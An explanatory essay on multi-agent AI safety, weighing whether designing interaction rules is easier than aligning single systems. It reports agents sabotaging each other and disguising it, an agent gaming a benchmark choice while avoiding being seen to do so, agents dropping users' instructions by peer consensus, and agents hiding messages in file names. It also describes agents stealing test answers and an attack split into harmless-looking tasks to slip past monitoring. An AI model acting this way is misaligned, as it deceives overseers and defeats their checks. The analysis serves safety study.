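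In these models, two agents choose at the same time without communicating, and the models haven't been tested on real systems. They also assume that the agents can override the manager. A designer who can take that ability away doesn't have to make the agents want to wait. If that isn't possible, Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for waiting, or designing their tasks so that the value of their combined actions is roughly the sum of the values of each action.

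### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested what happens when real models have incompatible instructions. Three copies of the same model each had to translate one shared program into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, with a four-hour limit per episode.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was runs that never settled.

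Anthropic's Mythos 5 model reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many successful runs, agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a human to decide.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster, and concludes that coordination doesn't come automatically from intelligence or from aligning each agent. On a real system, two hours of sabotage could do a lot of damage, even if the agents apologized afterward.

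It is debatable whether these agents were aligned. Each was trying to carry out its instructions, but hardly anyone who asks for a translated program wants their agent to attack a colleague's work, so part of the failure was ordinary misalignment. But misalignment didn't cause the underlying conflict, since even three perfectly considerate agents couldn't have satisfied three users who wanted different languages. A rule about who may change the program would have settled that conflict in advance.

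Agents reached some truces without their users' agreement. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language, while taking care "not to be seen as metric shopping". Asking the users would have been safer, because an agent that drops its instructions when its peers agree on something else may also drop them when the peers agree on something harmful. Anderson points out that developers want agents to resist a group's bad ideas without becoming so attached to their own task that they fight over it.

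### Harm without a single culprit

Agents in a larger economy might never notice that they are in a conflict. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how humanity could die out without any single person or system causing it.

In his main story, companies start using AI software for management. Those that automate most make faster and better deals, so the others have to follow. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mainly with one another, and regulators can't keep up. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are sure the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and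 machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time because competition pushes production in the same direction whoever takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member. He sees making such processes safe as a problem of mechanism design. He also wants AI systems to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, and he considers both kinds of work valuable.

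Several readers objected in the comments that the companies in the story are clearly misaligned. An AI chief executive that wanted what its board wanted would tell the board where things were heading. If oxygen was running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it did to build factories. Keeping a board happy while leading it to an outcome it doesn't want is a standard example of misalignment. Aligned advisers would also warn governments, and a few large powers could then agree to slow down, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war. On this view, aligning each system with its own principal would remove most of the risk, because the systems would foresee the disaster and negotiate a way out.

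Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition reduces it. Regular meetings with the board keep a chief executive's aims close to the board's, but they also slow the company. Each board therefore tells its AI system to check in less often, although all the boards would prefer that every company slowed down. They are in the same position as the users of the booking assistants, and competition law may stop them from agreeing to slow down.

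In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the two sides disagree about how capable the group would be. The critics are right that Critch's ending requires either misaligned systems or very poor bargaining, and he accepts that it involves a failure to bargain. They mostly expect good bargaining to follow from intelligence and from the small number of governments that would need to agree. That is more plausible than expecting it to follow from alignment, which the independence result rules out. The truces between Mythos 5 agents support the critics a little, but those agents were three copies of one model in an obvious conflict, and copies often choose alike. Agreement is much harder to reach among thousands of companies when the damage is slow and whoever holds out makes a profit.

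### Does the pattern of interaction matter more than alignment?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that alignment matters less than how designers connect the agents. They argue that safety depends mainly on who sees whose work, in what order, and who makes the final decision.

Groups of four agents assessed 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, they worked in sequence, and each saw what the earlier ones had written. In the other, they worked separately and a fifth agent acted as judge.

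| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Reordering the same four agents can change the loan approval rate by more than 20 percentage points. Within a sequence, the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time. Because the outcome changed with the order, the later agents were probably following the first rather than reaching the same view independently.

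But the experiment can't show that the pattern matters more than alignment, because Bajaj and colleagues didn't compare well-aligned models with badly aligned ones. They gave the agents the same roles throughout, and those roles had different priorities, so it isn't surprising that it mattered which agent went first and which had the last word.

Bajaj and colleagues argue that changing the rules just replaces one failure with another, but their results for larger models partly contradict this. The range of approval rates fell from 59 points for the small model to about 21 for the large ones. When the agents worked separately, the small model approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores, while the larger Llama model approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. With the larger model, separate judgments removed the effect of order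 and still distinguished good risks from bad ones. All three models are old and small by current standards.

Other experiments make a better case for the narrower claim that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 15 kinds of simulation, changing features such as who could talk to whom while keeping the agents' roles and goals fixed. Groups often sided with a majority or an apparent authority against better evidence, and warnings often failed to stop agents from exploiting a situation that rewarded it.

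*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team built from the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for business advice in situations based on real US enforcement cases. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that had led a real lender into discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to build a news recommender, which could gain views by spreading misinformation, and a hospital program, which could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

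Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the advice tasks, ethics meant following principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. On a scale from 1 to 7, the single agent's advice scored 2.92 points higher for ethics. Single agents refused more often, which explains some of the gap, but 2.27 points remained without the refusals. An AI model graded the proposals, but human raters who didn't know which ones came from teams found the same difference in a sample of 74.

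The tasks deliberately made profit conflict with ethics, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model or team behaves this way. But because the model was the same in both cases, a difference in training can't explain the gap. They found two main causes in the agents' messages. Agents working on a small part of a problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole problem, and agents that behaved well failed to correct the others. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it.

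Adding a simple review step didn't eliminate the gap. A rule that sent every refusal to a person might work better, because the team could no longer hide an agent's objection from the client by leaving that agent out.

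## Whether the problem is easier or harder than aligning one system

If aligned agents can still form an unsafe group, people who build AI systems have to align each system and also design the rules under which the systems interact. Sceptics of game-theoretic design say that designing the rules is no easier than aligning each system, but "no easier" can mean several things.

"Harder" can mean that one problem contains the other. Lining up a class by height also identifies the tallest pupil, so it is at least as hard as finding that pupil. "Harder" can also mean that safety with many agents takes more computation or communication. Or it can mean that rules work only if people can trust several other things, and that earning this trust is as hard as aligning one system. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a thousand easy sums can take longer than one hard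 proof, even though far more people can do the sums.

### Does safety for many include safety for one?

The argument from containment is short:

1. A design that makes AI agents safe has to work for any number of agents.
2. It therefore works when there is only one agent.
3. A single agent that is safe is aligned.
4. Whoever finds such a design has therefore solved alignment.

Many designs don't have to work for every number of agents. Peer scoring needs a second report to compare with the first. The doctor gets honest advice only while her two advisers compete for her trust. A design that is safe with two agents but unsafe with one can't contain a solution to the one-agent problem.

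A developer with a single model could try to supply the missing agent by running a copy. This works for debate, because two copies given opposite rewards compete with each other. Progress on debate is therefore also progress on aligning one model. Running a copy doesn't work in the doctor's case, because a copy of an adviser has the same bias. So the containment argument fails against designs that need agents with different goals, but it still has force against designs that can use copies.

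The claim that a safe agent must be aligned is also doubtful. The booking platform's fee would stop a lone assistant from reserving the whole town, but it wouldn't change the assistant's goals. If "safe" only means that there is no catastrophe, a misaligned agent can be safe because it can't do much. The claim is more plausible if "safe" means that people always get the best result, since an agent that reliably achieved this would behave like an aligned one.

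The argument does apply to collusion. If three agents share all their information and follow one plan, they are in effect a single agent with the abilities of all three. A design that stays safe however the agents collude must therefore be safe against that combined agent. The same is true of a design that must stay safe even if one agent buys up or outgrows the rest. Guaranteeing safety in these cases includes solving a harder form of the one-agent problem. Drexler's plan avoids this difficulty by trying to prevent collusion, so it gives no protection if the agents collude anyway.

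Aligning one system doesn't make many interacting systems safe either, as the delegation games showed. But *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a post that sorts the arguments on this subject, expresses doubt that anyone has given a compelling reason to expect catastrophe from interactions among many aligned systems.

Aligning one system may also be a game with many players, since more than a billion people use language models every week. Jaques, in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, points out that safety training usually treats a model's users as a fixed environment, although they respond to what the model does. If a developer trains a model to refuse one trick, some users will look for another.

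### What the rules need before they can work

A safety guarantee for many interacting agents depends on a correct objective, a trustworthy enforcer and agents that respond as the designer predicts. Sceptics argue that meeting each of these conditions requires solving part of the alignment problem.

A designer who wants the best possible outcome has to say what "best" means, just as a developer does when writing a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies an argument by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, no single score can represent them all, and a mechanism like VCG has no meaningful total to maximise. A designer could rule out any option that another beats on every value, but somebody would still have to choose among the rest.

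A designer who only wants to prevent certain harms has a less demanding problem, because banning password theft doesn't require deciding how much liberty is worth relative to mercy. The designer also only has to write the objective down, without having to train a model to adopt it.

If a simple program can enforce the rules, the program has to be kept secure, which is a different problem from alignment. If enforcement takes judgement, the regress of guardians suggests that some AI enforcer will have to be aligned. Aligning the enforcer may still be easier than aligning the agents it watches, since it has a narrow job and may need less ability. But if only a system as capable as those agents can recognise their offences, aligning the enforcer is the same problem as aligning them.

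Predicting how agents respond is a different problem from alignment, because the designer has to discover an agent's goals instead of choosing them. A bank can estimate whether a borrower will repay without improving her character. But the bank has records of millions of earlier borrowers, while a designer may know very little about a new model from another company. The two problems also overlap, because a reliable way to discover agents' goals would help developers a lot by letting them see when training had gone wrong and try again.

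Which approach is easier depends on how likely the requirements are to be met, not just on how many there are. If each of the three has an independent 90% chance of being met, there is a 73% chance that all of them will be. That is better than a 50% chance of aligning one system but worse than an 80% chance. Sceptics have a good case that rules don't entirely avoid the alignment problem, but meeting several weaker requirements could still be easier than aligning one system.

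### What it costs to agree

Nayebi tries to measure the difficulty of alignment by how much the parties have to communicate. There are N parties, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a score. The parties start with different beliefs and see different parts of the situation. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective f and every pair of parties i and k,

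|Eᵢ(f) − Eₖ(f)| ≤ ε with probability above 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ(f) is the score that party i expects. In other words, any two parties must give nearly the same estimate nearly all the time. Nayebi's general lower bound is that, in the worst case, the number of bits they exchange grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The proof uses an example in which each party has a private number and the score depends on the total. Suppose each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the parties must agree on the total to within ε = 0.01 with probability 1 − δ = 95%. By the proof's formula, one pair needs at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)), or about 5.6 bits. One person and one AI system with five objectives would therefore need at least 28 bits. If every pair needs its own 5.6 bits for each of the five objectives, ten parties (45 pairs) need about 1,250 bits, and a hundred parties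 (4,950 pairs) need about 138,000.

But the parties in Nayebi's model broadcast their messages, so one message can inform all the others. Suppose each party announces which of 50 equal slices contains its number, which takes 6 bits. The others assume the number is in the middle of that slice, so they are wrong by at most 0.005. Any two parties then make the same assumptions about everyone else and disagree only about their own two numbers, so their totals differ by at most 0.01. For five objectives, ten parties need 300 bits and a hundred need 3,000. In the proof's own example, the number of bits therefore grows in proportion to the number of parties, and the proof doesn't establish that it must grow with the square of the number of parties.

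Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, also found a much gentler increase. In their protocol, the number of times each party has to speak doesn't depend on how many parties there are, and one party can act as a hub for the rest. People may not need all the AI systems to agree with one another. If nine systems each have to agree with one person, only nine of the 45 pairs among the ten parties matter.

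In Nayebi's result, adding objectives increases the communication needed to align one AI system just as it does for many. This part of the result supports the view that nobody can encode all human values, but it doesn't make many agents harder to align than one. The number of possible situations, D, could matter more. For a broad class of protocols in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, Nayebi's bound includes a term proportional to D. Adding agents can make D grow very quickly. For example, ten agents that can each be in ten conditions have 10 billion joint conditions.

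Even two parties may need around a million samples to notice that their beliefs differ, if they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling and disagree only about an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the most dangerous situations instead of trying to cover everything equally.

He also calculates that two parties with limited computing power could need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long, even with one objective and the very loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2. That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement must take so long. With the same tolerances, the theorem of Collina and colleagues guarantees agreement within 1/(ε²δ) = 8 rounds in at least half of conversations. Their parties only have to make forecasts that aren't biased in light of what the other party has just said, which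 is less demanding than imitating perfect reasoners. But they learn to do this over many conversations, finding out the truth after each one, and people can't learn about catastrophes that way.

Nayebi's model leaves out the central worry about misaligned agents, that they may want something different from what people want. In the model, the parties report their beliefs honestly and only have to agree on estimates. An AI system could agree completely with people about what they want and still not do it. People could also reach agreement with the system by adopting its mistakes.

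Nayebi argues that dishonest messages can only make agreement harder, and *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) gives one reason. If agents' objectives differ and nobody can verify their messages, a listener will expect exaggeration and believe only coarse statements. In a standard example from economics, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's estimate to be 0.05 too high. The sender can credibly tell the listener, at most, which of three bands contains the number. Sending more bits doesn't help, because the limit comes from the difference in their objectives.

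In other respects the model may exaggerate the difficulty. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits even when a short conversation is enough for a good decision. The number of agents may not be the best measure of difficulty either. In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), the minimum amount of communication needed between one person and one AI system grows with the gap between the distinctions each can make. Ten systems slightly more capable than people could then be easier to align than one that is far more capable.

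### Predicting what the agents will do

A designer also has to know how agents will behave under the rules, which usually means finding the equilibria. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

One slow way to find an equilibrium is to guess which choices each agent will sometimes make and check each guess by solving some equations. Two agents with two choices each require at most 9 guesses, but with 30 choices each, the maximum is about a billion billion. For a single agent with 30 options and known payoffs, the designer only has to compare 30 numbers.

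Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every game. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same kind of reason that every game has an equilibrium. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria in these games would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007).

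Two players with exactly opposed interests, such as debaters, are an exception because a fast method exists for them. But *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete again when each side is a team of two, so giving each debater a partner can make prediction hard.

The agents may have as much trouble finding an equilibrium as the designer does. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets, the difficulty of finding them should matter too. It also matters for safety, since a theorem about equilibria guarantees little about agents that never reach one. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) shows that when two players each know only their own payoffs, finding even an approximate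 equilibrium can require them to exchange almost as much information as a whole payoff table contains. If each player has 1,000 choices, that table has a million entries.

Göös and Rubinstein's result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but the claim that equilibria are hard to compute does. A fast method would exist if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow still described whether P equals NP as an open question in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Designers may also need only approximate predictions, and the hardness of finding an equilibrium to within a small fixed error depends on further assumptions, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Such assumptions can turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *Another Step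 Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions an algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which many hardness results relied.

These are also results about the worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that programs now solve many practical examples of problems that are hard in general. A designer can also choose a game that is easy to predict. In the computing-time auction, for example, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, so nobody has to compute an equilibrium. But *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) finds that computing an exact equilibrium becomes hard again in auctions of this kind when bidders have budgets, as most AI agents would. The hardness results are a good reason to keep rules simple, but they don't show that safe rules are impossible.

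### The case that many agents are easier

Krier, a specialist in AI governance, thinks some features of multi-agent systems make them easier to control than a single powerful model. People can't directly see a model's motives, but agents that share a job have to send each other messages, which people can record, limit and check. He compares this to a company that requires staff to put everything in writing instead of whispering in hallways.

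Rules can also require evidence of how an agent did its work. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Krier suggests accepting an answer only if the record shows that the agent found it in the intended way, so that a stolen answer would get no credit.

This works only if people know where to look. Anderson describes how those agents left one another messages in file names inside internal software. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing it, and the agents later set it up again. The incident shows that agents can communicate through something nobody designed as a channel. It doesn't show that monitoring fails, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests.

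People can also read every message and miss the meaning. In 2025 a hacking group split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the tasks were harmful in combination.

Krier's second argument is that human institutions work without anyone verifying people's values. Companies divide authority and audit their staff, and competition authorities pardon the first cartel member to report the others. He thinks designers have even more power over AI agents. They can copy an agent, replace it or give it false information, so it has to treat any task as a possible test and any other agent as a possible copy of itself. They can also add a check or remove a permission much faster than they can retrain a model.

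But institutions rely on knowing a lot about people in general. Most employees have some conscience, need their salaries and can't copy themselves, and a dishonest employee is rarely far more capable than all the auditors. None of this has to be true of AI agents. Krier replies that intelligence doesn't overcome every obstacle, just as a fast car can't get past a speed bump by accelerating. Capable agents might still find a way around an obstacle, as the agents with the hidden message board did. Krier also accepts that human institutions decay and that aligning individual models remains necessary.

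His third argument is that one failure need not be fatal in a system with many parts, because the other parts can contain it. An array of cheap disks can similarly keep data safe when one breaks. Older work on AI safety, by contrast, often imagined a single, decisively powerful system that its makers had to get right the first time.

Whether this helps depends on how many agents it takes to cause a disaster and whether they fail together. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The table shows the chance that enough of them are misaligned to cause a disaster.

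| | One bad agent is enough | It takes a majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents fail independently** | 64% | Less than one in a billion |
| **All fail together or none does** | 5% | 5% |

A single system with the same 5% chance would be safer than 20 independent agents if any one agent could release a deadly virus, but far more dangerous if most of the agents had to cooperate to cause harm. Anderson thinks developers underestimate the chance that agents will fail together. Agents that work on the same code or read the same website could all encounter something that makes them misbehave, even if none had a bad goal beforehand. He recommends using monitors from a different family of models to make a shared failure less likely. These monitors protect people only if they can stop a bad agent before it acts.
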